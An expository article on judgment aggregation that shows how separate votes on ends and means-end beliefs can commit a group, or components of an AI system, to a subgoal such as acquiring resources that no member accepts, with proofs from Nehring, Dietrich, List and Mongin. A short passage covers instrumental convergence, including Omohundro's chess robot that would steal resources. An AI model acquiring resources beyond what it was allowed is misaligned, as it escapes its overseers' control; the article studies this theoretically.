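# How combining separate votes on ends and means can commit a group to a subgoal no member accepts

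## The question: can a group adopt a means that none of its members accepts?

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' answers to connected questions into answers for the group as a whole. Economists, philosophers, lawyers, political scientists and computer scientists work on it because courts, boards, legislatures and expert panels all face the problem. The field grew out of a problem with voting. If a group votes separately on each reason for an action, the results can support the action even though most or even all of the members think the group should not take it. When some of the reasons concern what the group wants and others concern what would bring it about, the action is a means to one of the group's ends, and the group may adopt a means that every member would reject.

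The clearest example is a hypothetical one from the philosopher Philip Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003). The employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on protecting the workplace against electrocution. They agree that three things matter: whether the danger is serious, whether the safety measure would work, and whether each of them could bear the loss of pay. An employee who answers yes to all three will favour the sacrifice, and everyone else will oppose it. After discussion, three employees, A, B and C, hold the views below (the last column adds up the votes).

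| Question | A | B | C | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the danger serious? | Yes | No | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| Would the measure work? | No | Yes | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| Is the loss bearable? | Yes | Yes | No | 2 of 3 |
| Give up the pay rise? | No | No | No | 0 of 3 |

A thinks the measure would not work, B thinks the danger is slight, and C finds the loss too great, so each is right, given that view, to reject the sacrifice. But suppose a chairperson calls for a show of hands on each of the three issues and derives the group's decision from the results. Each issue passes by two votes to one, so the group commits to the sacrifice. In Pettit's account, the chair can then announce that "our intention is fixed", even though no member intends to make the sacrifice.

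An issue keeps its majority only if at most one of the three employees votes no on it, so the three issues allow at most three noes in total. For all three employees to refuse the sacrifice, each must vote no at least once. Each employee must therefore vote no on exactly one issue, and each on a different one. An employee who switched a no to a yes would favour the sacrifice, and one who switched a yes to a no would defeat an issue. Larger groups have some slack. Five people voting on three issues can cast six noes, two per issue, without defeating any issue, and only five noes are needed for all of them to refuse.

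### Ends, means and ways of voting

An *end* is a state of affairs that a member or a group wants for its own sake, or takes as a given goal. For the employees, it is a workplace free of electrocutions. A *means-end belief* is a belief that some action would bring about an end, or that the end requires it, such as "the measure would work." An *instrumental subgoal* is something that a person or group pursues only because it serves an end. The pay sacrifice is a clear example, since nobody wants lower pay and its only purpose is to free up money.

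The example doesn't fit the division into ends and means perfectly. The employees vote on whether the danger is serious enough to act on, not on whether they want to be safe, which they all take for granted. Whether the loss is bearable is a judgment of cost rather than an end or a means-end belief, and the example would not work without it, as shown below.

The separate questions put to the group are the *premises*, and the decision that follows from the answers is the *conclusion*. A member *endorses* a subgoal if their own answers to all the premises support it. By that test, none of A, B and C endorses the sacrifice. A group *commits* itself to a subgoal if the subgoal follows from the premises the group has accepted and the rule of inference it has agreed on. The employees' rule is that three yeses mean giving up the rise, so their three votes commit them to giving it up. This does not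 settle whether they ought to go along with the result, or whether they will. A *unanimity violation* occurs when the group's derived conclusion is the opposite of what every member concludes, as in the employees' vote.

Whether the group adopts the sacrifice depends on its *aggregation rule*, which turns the members' answers into one group answer. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, define such a rule as a function from each possible combination of individual judgments to a collective judgment, which is broad enough to include majority voting, averaging and dictatorship. Under a *premise-based procedure*, the group decides each premise separately and derives the conclusion from those decisions, as the chairperson did. Under a *conclusion-based procedure*, each member draws a conclusion and the group votes on the conclusions, so the employees would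 reject the sacrifice by three votes to none.

In List's (2009) *The theory of judgment aggregation*, the premise-based rule has the group accept every statement under consideration that follows logically from the premises that win a majority. The conclusion-based rule has the group accept only the conclusions that win a majority, and derives nothing further from them. So employees who voted on the conclusion would keep their pay rise but have no collective opinion on whether the wiring is dangerous. The *quota* is the share of members that the yes votes must exceed for the group to accept a premise. It is one half under simple majority voting, but a group may choose another.

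### When only a majority refuses

Most of the literature is about a milder case, which Dietrich and List illustrate with three experts who make judgments about the year 2050. Statement p is that the atmospheric concentration of greenhouse gases will exceed 650 parts per million of carbon dioxide equivalent, and q is that the Arctic Ocean will be free of ice. The experts also judge the statement "if p then q".

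| Statement | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Majority view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | True | True | False | True |
| If p then q | True | False | True | True |
| q | True | False | False | False |

Each expert's views are consistent, but the majority views in the last column are not. The majority accepts p and "if p then q", which together imply q, yet it rejects q. This is the *discursive dilemma*. The panel can follow its votes on the premises and accept q, although two members reject it, or it can reject q and hold contradictory views.

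Here Expert 1 accepts q, so if the panel follows its premises, at least one member agrees with the outcome. Among the employees, nobody does. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, print the employees' table next to a court case of the milder type and trace the difference to the overlap between majorities. The members who accept the conclusion are exactly those who belong to the majority on every premise. One judge does so in the court case, but no employee does. With majority voting on only two premises, there is always such a member, because two majorities of the same group must overlap. In an earlier version of the employees' example, in Pettit's *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (2001), the employees consider only the danger and the effectiveness of the measure, and C says yes to both and favours the sacrifice. The later version keeps all six of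 those answers and adds the question of whether the loss is bearable. C says no to this, so no employee favours the sacrifice. Theorems on unanimity violations extend the reasoning to other numbers of premises and other quotas.

The form of the experts' table is still useful for thinking about means and ends. If p is "we should pursue this end" and the conditional is "if we pursue it, we should acquire these resources", then q is a subgoal, "we should acquire these resources". List has a similar example, in which a government votes on whether it can afford a budget deficit and on whether, if it can, it should spend more on health care. But a conditional premise constrains the conclusion less than the employees' rule does. Expert 3 rejects p and accepts "if p then q", which leaves q open, so rejecting q is an extra judgment. The employees had agreed to require three yeses, so their refusals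 follow from their answers. A member of some other group might not endorse a subgoal, in the sense defined above, and still want it for an unrelated reason. The group violates unanimity only if it adopts a subgoal that every member rejects.

### From courtrooms to groups in general

The problem became known through courts with several judges. The American legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager discussed it in *Unpacking the Court* (1986). In the standard example, a court must find a defendant liable for breach of contract if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Two of three judges find that there was a contract, two find a breach, and only one finds both. The defendant loses if the court counts votes on each issue but wins if it counts votes on liability. Kornhauser later named this the doctrinal paradox. According to List, Vacca had already given a similar example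 in 1921. In *The One and the Many* (1993), Kornhauser and Sager thought neither way of counting was always better, and proposed that the judges hold a "metavote" on which one to use in each case.

Pettit generalized the problem beyond legal doctrine. He called it "discursive" because any group that decides things for reasons can run into it, and he preferred "dilemma" to "paradox" because the group faces a hard choice rather than a contradiction. List and Pettit then proved the first general theorem, which applies whenever the questions include two independent statements and a compound of them such as "p and q". It shows that no aggregation rule can guarantee the group a complete and consistent set of judgments if the rule must handle every combination of rational individual views, weigh all members equally and use the same criterion for every statement. The theorem is about consistency,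 but a consistent group can still arrive at something that all its members reject, as the employees do in their premise-based vote.

The votes can take place at different times, and groups often settle their goals long before they choose the means. Pettit gives the example of a political party that promises in March not to raise taxes, promises in June to spend more on defence, and has to decide in September about the rest of its spending. If it sticks to its earlier votes, it has to hold other spending down, though only one member in three wants that. The party never votes on the whole package at once. The decisions can also be split within an AI system, as when one *component* (an agent or model that produces its own judgments or outputs) sets the goals and another does the planning.

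### Why resources are the subgoal of interest

A guard against electrocution serves little beyond a single end, but resources such as money, computing capacity or access serve many, which is why they matter most here. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a system can do more towards almost any goal with more space, time, free energy and matter, so a sufficiently powerful AI will try to acquire them whatever its goal. His example is a robot that wants only to play chess and that, without careful design, would steal resources to do so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the idea part of a broader thesis, instrumental convergence, which holds that a wide range of ends have common means. Another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, questions the thesis. He used decision theory to model an agent with randomly selected desires, and concluded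 that we should not think it more likely than not that the agent would choose to acquire resources. One objection is that his models include little that resembles acquiring something now for use later. The question about groups depends only on a weaker claim than the disputed thesis, namely that many of the ends a group might plausibly vote for would make the same subgoal an option to consider.

If resources serve nearly every end, members with quite different ends will each have a reason to acquire them, so unanimous refusal becomes less likely. Suppose three members each want a different end, and any one of those ends would justify raising money. All three then favour raising money, but each end loses by two votes to one, so a premise-based procedure leaves the group with no end and no reason to raise money. This also violates unanimity, but here the group rejects a means that every member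 wants. The usefulness of resources therefore cannot by itself lead a group to adopt a means that no member accepts. There must also be premises that a member who sees the use of the resources can still reject, such as that the cost is bearable, that the acquisition is lawful, or that the group needs the resources rather than merely finding them handy. Employee C, for example, accepts the danger and the remedy but not the cost.

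Omohundro's argument concerns a single system with a single goal. He mentions collective agents only in passing, remarking that conflict between individually rational parts often makes the whole irrational. He does not ask whether the parts would accept the subgoals of the whole.

### Possibility, frequency and occurrence

The employees' table proves that a group of three people voting on three premises can commit itself to a means that no member endorses. The remaining questions are how many premises this requires, which quotas allow it, and what happens if different members decide different premises or if they report probabilities instead of voting yes or no.

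Proving that this can happen doesn't show how often it would. In *The Many as One*, Kornhauser and Sager (2004) write that in most court cases the two ways of counting give the same result. Pettit argues that any group with a lasting purpose will almost inevitably meet the discursive dilemma, because its past decisions accumulate and constrain new ones. Both could be right, since a rare event becomes likely over enough decisions. But both claims concern the milder case, and a unanimous rejection requires a more specific pattern of votes. If the votes against different premises tend to come from the same few people, everyone else accepts the whole package, so the rejection isn't unanimous. The group is close to the employees' position when each member has one objection and the objections differ.

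The examples so far don't show whether any group has actually done this, because their votes are invented. Pettit calls his own example "stylized". Showing that a real group did it would require evidence of how the group decided each premise, what every member concluded about the subgoal, and that the group adopted the subgoal because it followed from the premises. Minutes that give only the final vote would not be enough. Nor would finding a group with a policy that its members dislike, because they may have reached it by bargaining, deferred to a boss, or changed their minds afterwards.

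## Proofs about yes-or-no votes on each premise

Suppose a group votes on only two premises: that some end is worth pursuing, and that acquiring a certain resource would achieve it. The members have agreed to acquire the resource if and only if each premise wins a majority. This group can never commit itself to acquiring a resource that no member endorses.

Suppose a group of n members passes both the end and the means-end belief by majority vote. Each received more than n/2 yes votes, so together they received more than n. Since there are only n members, at least one of them voted yes on both, and by the agreed rule that member endorses acquiring the resource.

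This guarantee is weak. In a group of 101, both premises can pass by 51 votes to 50 with only one person in both majorities, and the group then acquires a resource that 100 of its members would refuse. The guarantee also holds only for strict majorities. Suppose four members split evenly on each premise and the chair breaks ties in favour of yes. If the two who want the end are the same two who doubt that the resource would help, the group adopts a subgoal that all four refuse.

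### A third premise

Groups usually care about more than whether a means would work. They may also ask whether some limit, such as a law, a budget or an earlier promise, rules it out. Adding "no limit forbids it" as a third premise removes the guarantee, because three majorities need not have a member in common. Pettit's employees, who each rejected a different premise, are an example. The same happens in a group of three if one member doesn't want the end, another thinks the resource wouldn't achieve it, and the third thinks the law forbids acquiring it. In *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (2005), the economist Klaus Nehring describes three judges who vote in the same pattern on whether a defendant had a duty of care, was negligent and caused the damage.

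Any group of five or more can also pass all three premises while every member refuses the resource, but a group of four can't. A strict majority of four is three, so each premise can pass with at most one no vote. That allows at most three no votes in total, so at least one of the four members votes yes on all three premises.

The same boundary appears when a group votes on statements one after another, following the majority on each unless its earlier decisions already imply the opposite answer. In *Unanimity Overruled*, Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2013) prove that such a group respects unanimity for every voting order and every combination of members' views exactly when no minimal conflict among the statements involves more than three of them. A minimal conflict is a set of answers that can't all hold together but could if any one were dropped. "We want the end", "the resource would achieve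 it" and "we won't acquire it" form a conflict of three, so a group voting only on those statements always respects unanimity. Adding the limit creates a conflict of four, so the group can overrule a view all its members share.

The result covers rankings as well as premises and conclusions. Imagine three equal blocs that rank four plans as follows:

- a, b, c, d
- b, c, d, a
- c, d, a, b

If the group first compares d with a, then a with b, then b with c, two thirds of the members prefer the first option in each pair. The group then has to rank d above c, though every member ranks c above d.

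### Stricter votes

One way to restore the guarantee is to make each premise harder to pass. If the quota is q, a premise passes only when fewer than (1 − q)n members vote no. So if K premises all pass, the members have cast fewer than K(1 − q)n noes in total. When K(1 − q) is at most 1, there are fewer noes than members, and somebody must have voted yes throughout. Rearranged, the condition is

q ≥ 1 − 1/K.

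The quota is one half for two premises, two thirds for three, three quarters for four and nine tenths for ten. The yes votes must exceed the quota, so nine members voting on three premises need at least seven yeses on each. With only six, each premise could get three noes, or nine in all, which is enough for every member to reject one premise.

Nehring shows that the quotas can differ as long as they add up to at least K − 1. A group with three premises can therefore keep simple majorities for the end and the means-end belief if it requires unanimity about the limit, since 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 = 2. At least one member belongs to both majorities, and that member accepts all three premises because everyone accepts the third. In practice, each member can veto anything they think a limit forbids, and a majority decides the other two questions.

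Higher quotas can block an acquisition that most members endorse. With a two-thirds quota, this happens if 60 per cent of the members accept all three premises and the other 40 per cent reject them all. A group may find this acceptable if it worries more about acquiring things nobody wants than about missing opportunities.

### Which decision rules allow a safe vote

So far the group has needed to accept every premise to reach a yes. Nehring's main results concern looser rules, which many groups use. In the model, n members vote on K premises. They disagree about the premises, but all accept the same *decision rule*, which lists the combinations of accepted premises that lead to a yes. Accepting one more premise never turns a yes into a no. The group settles each premise from the votes on that premise alone. An extra yes vote never causes a premise to be rejected, and the group always follows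 a unanimous vote on a premise. Otherwise the voting can take any form, such as setting different quotas for different premises or giving some members' votes more weight.

Nehring asks when such a group respects unanimity, meaning that it never adopts a subgoal that every member's answers reject and never refuses one that every member's answers support. If the decision rule is a plain conjunction ("a and b and c"), the group can't refuse a subgoal that every member's answers support, because everyone has then accepted every premise and so every premise passes. Such a refusal can happen with other decision rules.

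Suppose the group adopts a subgoal when at least L of K premises pass. By the same counting as before, the average quota must be at least 1 − 1/L to keep the group from adopting a subgoal that every member refuses. To keep the group from refusing a subgoal that every member endorses, the average quota can be at most 1/(K − L + 1). The group refuses as soon as K − L + 1 premises fail. If the quotas on those premises are too high, the members can split into blocs that each support a different one of them, along with the L − 1 premises outside that set. Every member then accepts L premises and endorses the subgoal, but the group refuses it because no bloc is large enough to pass its premise.

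For "at least two of three", the quota's floor and ceiling are both one half, so majority voting works. For "at least two of four", the quota would have to be at least one half and at most one third, which is impossible. Suppose three members use majority voting, all accept the first premise, and each accepts a different one of the other three. Each member accepts two premises and so endorses the subgoal, but only the first premise passes, so the group rejects the subgoal. For "at least three of four", suppose nobody accepts the fourth premise and the members divide over the other three as the employees did. Each member then accepts two premises but the group accepts three, so the group endorses a subgoal that no member accepts. Nehring proves that with four or more premises, and L greater than 1 but less than K, every premise-by-premise rule except dictatorship fails for some pattern of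 votes.

All these bounds come from one test, which a rule passes exactly when it respects unanimity in both directions. For any smallest set of premises whose acceptance is enough for a yes, if we pick any coalition large enough to carry each premise, some member must belong to all the coalitions. The same must hold for any smallest set of premises whose rejection is enough for a no, with coalitions large enough to defeat each premise. The argument about two overlapping majorities is the simplest case.

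Majority voting passes the test when none of these smallest sets has more than two premises. Nehring calls decision rules that meet this condition *simple*, and they never involve more than four premises. Two examples are "at least two of three" and "(a and b) or (c and d)".

For other decision rules, much depends on whether any premise is *necessary*, so that the group can't say yes without it, or *sufficient*, so that the group says yes on that premise alone. The *core* is what remains after setting aside such premises one at a time, checking the remaining rule each time, until no premise is left or none of those left is necessary or sufficient. The table states Nehring's classification in these terms.

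| Core of the decision rule | Example | Can separate votes on premises respect unanimity in both directions? |
|---|---|---|
| No core | a and b and c | Yes, with suitable quotas |
| The whole rule, and simple | (a and b) or (c and d) | Yes, by majority voting if the number of members is odd |
| Part of the rule, and simple | g and [(a and b) or (c and d)] | Yes, but on some premise a single member can force the result |
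| Part of the rule, and not simple | g and [(a and b) or (c and d) or (e and f)] | Only if one member decides every premise in the core |
| The whole rule, and not simple | (a and b) or (c and d) or (e and f) | Only if one member decides everything |

Even in the top row the quotas can be extreme. A conjunction of six premises needs a quota of five sixths. For "f or e or (d and (c or (b and a)))", which also uses six premises and has no core, Nehring calculates that some premise must require at least nine tenths of the votes either to pass or to fail. In a small group, even a lower quota can give every member a veto. When three people vote on a conjunction of three premises, a two-thirds quota amounts to unanimity.

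### One resource, three ends

The bottom row matters for resources because resources have many uses. Suppose a group is deciding whether to raise money that could build a clinic, a school or a shelter. For each project, it votes on whether the project is worth having and whether the money would get it built. Let a and b be these two premises for the clinic, c and d for the school, and e and f for the shelter. The group raises the money if both premises pass for at least one project: (a and b) or (c and d) or (e and f).

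No premise is necessary for a yes, since the money might serve another project, and none is sufficient. To reach a no, the group has to reject at least one premise for each of the three projects, so the smallest sets of premises whose rejection guarantees a no have three members. The decision rule isn't simple, and by Nehring's theorem only a dictatorship will respect unanimity in both directions.

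For quotas, the proof takes a few lines of arithmetic. If the group is never to raise money that nobody endorses raising, the quotas on a and b must add up to at least 1, and so must those on c and d and those on e and f. All six therefore add up to at least 3. The group must also raise the money when everyone endorses raising it. Suppose everyone thinks the money would get any of the projects built, but the members split into three blocs that each want a different one. Every member then endorses raising the money. If the quotas on a, c and e added up to more than 1, each bloc could be too small to carry its own project, and the group would refuse to raise the money. Those three quotas can therefore add up to at most 1. The same limit applies to b, d and f, because the members could all want all three projects but split into blocs that disagree about which one the money would get built. All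 six quotas therefore add up to at most 2, which contradicts the requirement that they add up to at least 3.

Unequal voting weights don't help either. Any coalition that can carry b must overlap with every coalition that can carry a. The people outside it therefore can't carry a, so the coalition can defeat a. Similarly, a coalition that can defeat a must overlap with every coalition that can defeat c, so it can carry c. Following these links around the six premises shows that the same coalitions, called decisive, can carry or defeat every one of them.

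If a coalition votes yes on a premise and everyone else votes no, the premise either passes or fails, so either the coalition or everyone else is decisive. Any three decisive coalitions must share a member. Otherwise, one could reject a, another c and the third e, with every other vote a yes. Each member would then accept both premises for at least one project, but the group would refuse the money. It follows that the overlap of two decisive coalitions is decisive. If it weren't, the people outside the overlap would form a third decisive coalition, and no one would belong to all three.

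Suppose the smallest decisive coalition has at least two members, and consider one of them. Either that person alone is decisive, or everyone else in the group is. If everyone else is decisive, then so is their overlap with the coalition, which is the coalition without that person. Both cases give a smaller decisive coalition, which is a contradiction. The smallest decisive coalition is therefore one person, who decides every premise.

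Under majority voting, the group can make only one of the two errors here. The clinic justifies raising the money only if both of its premises win majorities, and any two majorities share a member. So the group never raises money that no member endorses raising. But it can refuse to raise money that every member endorses raising, as when three members each want a different project. This couldn't happen with only two possible projects, because the decision rule would be simple.

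The group could try to repair the error by letting one third of the votes approve a project while requiring more than two thirds for each means-end belief. This works if members disagree only about ends and agree about what the money would achieve. But it can fail when they disagree about the facts. Suppose three members want all three projects, but each thinks the money would get only one built, and each names a different one. Then no means-end belief gets enough votes, and the group again refuses what all of them want.

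If we add a third premise for each project, that no limit forbids raising money for it, majority voting can adopt a subgoal that everyone refuses. In the table, nobody wants the school or the shelter, so the other premises about them make no difference.

| Premise | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic is worth having | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The money would get it built | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
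| No limit forbids raising it for the clinic | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The school is worth having | No | No | No | No |
| The shelter is worth having | No | No | No | No |
| Raise the money? | No | No | No | Yes |

Having more possible uses for the money protects the group from this error only if some member accepts all three premises for one of those uses. The group can also prevent the error by requiring more than two thirds of the votes on every premise. More generally, if the longest list of premises needed to justify a subgoal has m items, requiring more than 1 − 1/m of the votes on every premise ensures that the group never adopts a subgoal everyone refuses. The impossibility results apply to groups that also want protection against the opposite error. A group that only wants to avoid adopting unwanted subgoals can always do so, though it will refuse more of what its members want.

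### Giving up separate votes

Recording how strongly a group's members support each premise, instead of a bare yes or no, does not change the group's decisions in the version Nehring tests. Each premise has a degree of truth, such as the share of members who accept it. An "and" statement is as true as its weakest part, an "or" statement is as true as its strongest, and the group acts if the whole formula scores above some threshold. The group would make the same decisions if it accepted each premise whose score exceeds that threshold and rejected the others.

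The *maxmin rule* is a more radical change because it decides all the questions together. It scores every complete and consistent set of answers, including the conclusion, by the number of members who agree with the set's least popular answer, and selects the set with the highest score. If every member rejects a set's conclusion, that set scores zero. Any member's own set scores at least one, since that member agrees with all of it. The rule can therefore never override a unanimous conclusion, whatever the decision rule.

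For Pettit's employees, giving up the pay rise scores zero, and keeping it scores one whether the group rejects one premise, two or all three. The maxmin rule therefore produces the decision everyone wants, but the seven combinations of rejected premises that would justify it are tied.

Its main drawback shows up in Nehring's example of seven judges, who will award damages if the defendant had a duty of care and was negligent. At first, four judges deny the duty and four find negligence. Then two of the judges who denied the duty come to accept it, while all seven keep their views on negligence.

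| | Duty | Negligence | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes before, yes to no | 3 to 4 | 4 to 3 | 2 to 5 |
| Maxmin answers before | No | Yes | No |
| Votes after, yes to no | 5 to 2 | 4 to 3 | 2 to 5 |
| Maxmin answers after | Yes | No | No |

After the change, majorities accept both premises, but only two judges would award damages. The maxmin rule removes the inconsistency by reversing the narrowest majority, so the court now denies negligence, although no judge has changed their vote on it. In Nehring's view the new finding is "merely a post-hoc rationalization" of the decision not to award damages, since the judges' opinions on duty have no bearing on whether the defendant was negligent. In a planning group, the official view of whether a means works could change because two members had come to favor the end. If the group reused that view in later plans, those plans could repeat the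 mistake. Not every rule that considers the questions together respects unanimity. Choosing the set of answers with the most total agreement respects it for some decision rules but not for others.

The maxmin rule has to respect unanimity only on the questions the group faces. Mongin (2008), in *Factoring out the impossibility of logical aggregation*, extends the requirement to compound statements in general. If a group must accept every either-or statement that all its members accept, including statements with as many parts as there are members, then its complete set of answers must always match some member's. Otherwise, each member would disagree with the group about at least one premise. Joining the members' answers on those premises with "or" would give a statement that every member accepts but the group must reject, because it rejects every part. This holds even if the group doesn't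 decide its premises separately. If it does, Mongin's main theorem shows that, for a rich enough set of compound statements, the group's answers always match the same member's.

Unlike Nehring's model, the theorem doesn't assume that extra support never hurts a premise. But it requires one rule to work for many compound statements at once, and Nehring finds such results less troubling because a group can fit its quotas to the decision it faces. For example, a two-thirds quota preserves unanimous verdicts on "a and b and c", but for "a or b or c" the quota can be no more than one third. Mongin would rather give up the demand that the group respect unanimity on compound statements, because people can all accept such a statement for conflicting reasons.

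### When the premises leave the decision open

In Nehring's model the premises always settle the decision, but a conditional premise can leave it open, as it did for the third climate expert. Dietrich and Mongin (2010), in *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation*, allow for this and identify which logical links between the premises lead to dictatorship. Dictatorship follows only if some minimal conflict includes at least three premises. The premises "we want this end", "nothing forbids it" and "if we want this end and nothing forbids it, we should acquire the resource" meet this condition, because together they conflict with refusing the resource, but any three of these four answers are compatible. Majority voting can therefore still commit the group to a resource that every member rejects.

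Dietrich and Mongin prove that, when that condition holds, a rule makes one member a dictator over the premises if it treats all premises and their negations alike, never counts extra support against a premise, and respects unanimity. The two-thirds quota avoids dictatorship only because it makes a yes harder to reach than a no.

Nehring and Puppe (2007), in *Justifiable Group Choice*, consider groups that vote on both a decision and the reasons for it, and that want the results to be consistent. If the reasons settle the decision completely, every voting rule that guarantees consistency gives some or all members a veto. More rules are possible if the reasons leave some discretion, as when a hiring committee agrees on certain necessary qualifications but not on what would be enough to get the job.

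A group deciding whether to acquire a resource could work the same way. Nobody may vote for the acquisition without accepting the end, the means-end belief and the absence of a limit, but a member may accept all three and still vote against it. The group can then settle all four questions by simple majority without contradicting itself, because everyone in a majority for the acquisition also accepts all three premises, so each premise passes. If the group rejects any premise, it can't acquire the resource, but accepting all three doesn't commit it to the acquisition, so it won't acquire a resource that every member refuses.

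## Proofs about dividing the premises among specialists

If a majority accepts each of two premises, at least one member accepts both, because any two majorities share a member. Groups that rely on specialists can lose this protection, because when some members decide whether the group wants an end and others decide whether the end requires a certain resource, there may be nobody whose opinion counts on both questions. Nehring gives the smallest example. Two people agree to act only if a and b are both true, and the first decides whether a is true while the second decides whether b is. Each accepts the premise they decide but thinks the other is false, so together they commit themselves to acting even though neither would act on their own judgment.

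Dietrich and List (2008), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, describe a committee with the same problem. Half its members are experts on carbon dioxide emissions and decide for the whole committee whether emissions are above a critical threshold. The other half are experts on the climate's response and decide whether emissions above the threshold would mean global warming. The committee's constitution also requires it to accept anything that all its members accept. The last row of the table shows what follows if the committee defers to its experts.

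| | Emissions are above the threshold | If they are, there will be global warming | There will be global warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions experts | True | False | False |
| Climate experts | False | True | False |
| Committee, following its experts | True | True | True |

Each expert's views are consistent, but the two statements the committee takes from them together imply that global warming will happen, which no member believes. The committee has to either limit the experts' authority or overrule an opinion all its members share.

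### Trustees and planners

In a 2004 working version of the paper, Dietrich and List use the same kind of conditional to express the claim that a political goal requires some action. Suppose the trustees of a charity decide whether to open a clinic, and its planners decide what opening one would require.

| | We should open the clinic | If we open it, we must borrow money | We should borrow money |
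|---|---|---|---|
| Trustees | Yes | No | No |
| Planners | No | Yes | No |
| Charity, following its specialists | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The trustees want the clinic and expect donations to pay for it. The planners think it could open only with a loan, but they don't want the clinic and see no other reason to borrow. Combining the trustees' goal with the planners' judgment commits the charity to a loan that every trustee and planner opposes. This holds for any number of trustees and planners, whether they are people or components of an AI system.

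If the planners thought that a loan would be enough to open the clinic, but not that it was necessary, the charity could agree with them, want the clinic, and still look for donations. It would be committed to borrowing only if it had also agreed, like the groups in Nehring's model, to borrow whenever both premises pass.

### Why no rule avoids the conflict

Dietrich and List prove that the problem doesn't depend on the details of these examples. Their theorems use three definitions.

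A member is *decisive* on a statement if the group accepts the statement exactly when that member does, and likewise for its negation. A subgroup is decisive if the group follows it whenever its members all agree. The definition doesn't specify what happens when they disagree, so it covers subgroups with very different internal rules.

The *agenda* is the set of statements that the group judges, together with their negations. It is *connected* if, for any two statements on it, some minimal conflict contains each statement or its negation. The charity's agenda is connected because "open the clinic", "if we open it, we must borrow" and "don't borrow" form a minimal conflict that covers all three questions.

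The *unanimity principle* requires the group to accept every statement that all its members accept. This includes negative statements, such as "we should not borrow money".

Theorem 1 concerns a group in which at least two members are each decisive on at least one statement. If the agenda is connected, no aggregation rule for such a group can both follow the unanimity principle and keep the group's judgments consistent for every combination of consistent and complete individual views. Theorem 2 extends this result to any two decisive subgroups with no members in common. If the agenda isn't connected, some assignment of the decisions avoids the problem.

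The proof of the theorem starts with one statement that the first subgroup decides and one that the second decides. Since the agenda is connected, some minimal conflict contains an answer to each, perhaps along with answers to other questions. Because the conflict is minimal, dropping either specialist answer leaves a consistent set. Everyone in the first subgroup can therefore accept every answer in the conflict except the second subgroup's, and everyone in the second can accept every answer except the first's. The remaining members can side with either subgroup. The group then accepts the whole conflict, because each subgroup is decisive on its own statement and the other answers are unanimous. In the charity's case, the specialist answers are the two premises, and the unanimous answer is "don't borrow".

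Conversely, suppose no minimal conflict links statements p and q. The group can take its answer on p from one member and its answer on q from another, then add everything that all members accept. The unanimous answers are consistent with the first member's answer on p, since that member accepts them all, and with the second member's answer on q for the same reason. The combined answers are therefore consistent, because any inconsistency would require a minimal conflict linking p and q.

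The theorem requires the group to be consistent but not to answer every question, so the charity can't avoid the result by leaving the loan undecided. Since every member accepts "don't borrow", the charity would violate the unanimity principle by taking no position on borrowing, and the two premises it accepts would still imply taking the loan.

### Sen's liberal paradox

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed that personal rights can conflict with the Pareto principle, which says that society should prefer whatever all its members prefer. Sen's example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Lewd and Prude. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd do so. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would rather read it than have nobody read it.

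If Lewd and Prude each choose between reading the book themselves and nobody reading it, society ranks Lewd reading it above nobody reading it, and nobody reading it above Prude reading it. But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the social ranking is circular.

Dietrich and List obtain this result from Theorem 1 by treating each comparison, such as "x is better than y", as a statement to accept or reject. Any two comparisons, or their reversals, can form part of a circle, so the agenda is connected. Theorem 1 is more general because it also covers statements that don't compare options, including conditionals about means and ends.

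They give a version of the story in which Lewd and Prude each own a copy of the book. Lewd wants to read it, and if he does, he wants Prude to read it too. Prude wants neither of them to read it, but would want to read it if Lewd did. Each decides about his own reading, so society accepts that Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't. This conflicts with a claim they both accept, that Prude should read the book if Lewd does.

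The charity would be in this position if it divided its decisions differently. Suppose the trustees decide on the clinic, a finance committee decides on the loan, and everyone agrees that the clinic needs the loan. If the trustees want both and the finance committee wants neither, the charity sets out to open a clinic while refusing the loan that all its members think the clinic needs. This split can't force the charity to borrow against everyone's wishes, because the finance committee would have to approve the loan. The danger of an unwanted subgoal comes from deciding the end and the means-end belief separately and then deriving the means from them.

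Giving each of the three questions to a different body is worse, because the decisions can contradict each other even without the unanimity principle. The trustees could approve the clinic, the planners could find that it needs a loan, and the finance committee could refuse the loan. Dietrich and List prove that a group can respect all its specialists' decisions and stay consistent only if no such combination of decisions is possible.

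### Shared members and weighted votes

Committees often share members, and many groups give experts extra influence instead of full control. Nehring's results cover these cases. They apply to any decision rule in which accepting one more premise never turns a yes into a no, and to groups that want to respect both a unanimous yes and a unanimous no. Nehring proves in Theorem 10 that if one coalition can make one premise pass or fail against everyone else's opposition, and another coalition can do the same for a different premise, the two coalitions must share a member. As a corollary, at least one person's vote must be able to affect both premises.

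Putting one member on both committees doesn't prevent the group from adopting a subgoal that no member accepts if the committees decide by majority. Suppose members 1, 2 and 3 of the charity vote on whether to open the clinic, and members 3, 4 and 5 vote on whether the clinic needs a loan. Members 1 and 2 want the clinic but don't think it needs a loan. Members 4 and 5 think it needs a loan but don't want it. Member 3 rejects both premises and is outvoted on both committees. The charity is then committed to borrowing, although all five members oppose it. If each committee had to accept its premise unanimously, the charity could borrow only if member 3 accepted both premises.

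When either of two premises is enough for a yes, dividing them leads to the opposite error. Suppose either a clinic or a school would justify a charity taking out a loan, and a separate department decides on each project. If the health department wants only the school and the education department wants only the clinic, everyone supports borrowing. But each department rejects its own project, so the charity doesn't borrow.

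Nehring's Proposition 12 concerns groups that let everyone vote on every premise but weight the votes by expertise. Suppose the charity's five members all vote on whether to open the clinic and on whether it needs a loan. Members 1 and 2 know the community well, so they have two votes each on the first question. Members 3 and 4 know finance, so they have two votes each on the second. On each question, the other three members have one vote each, for a total of seven votes.

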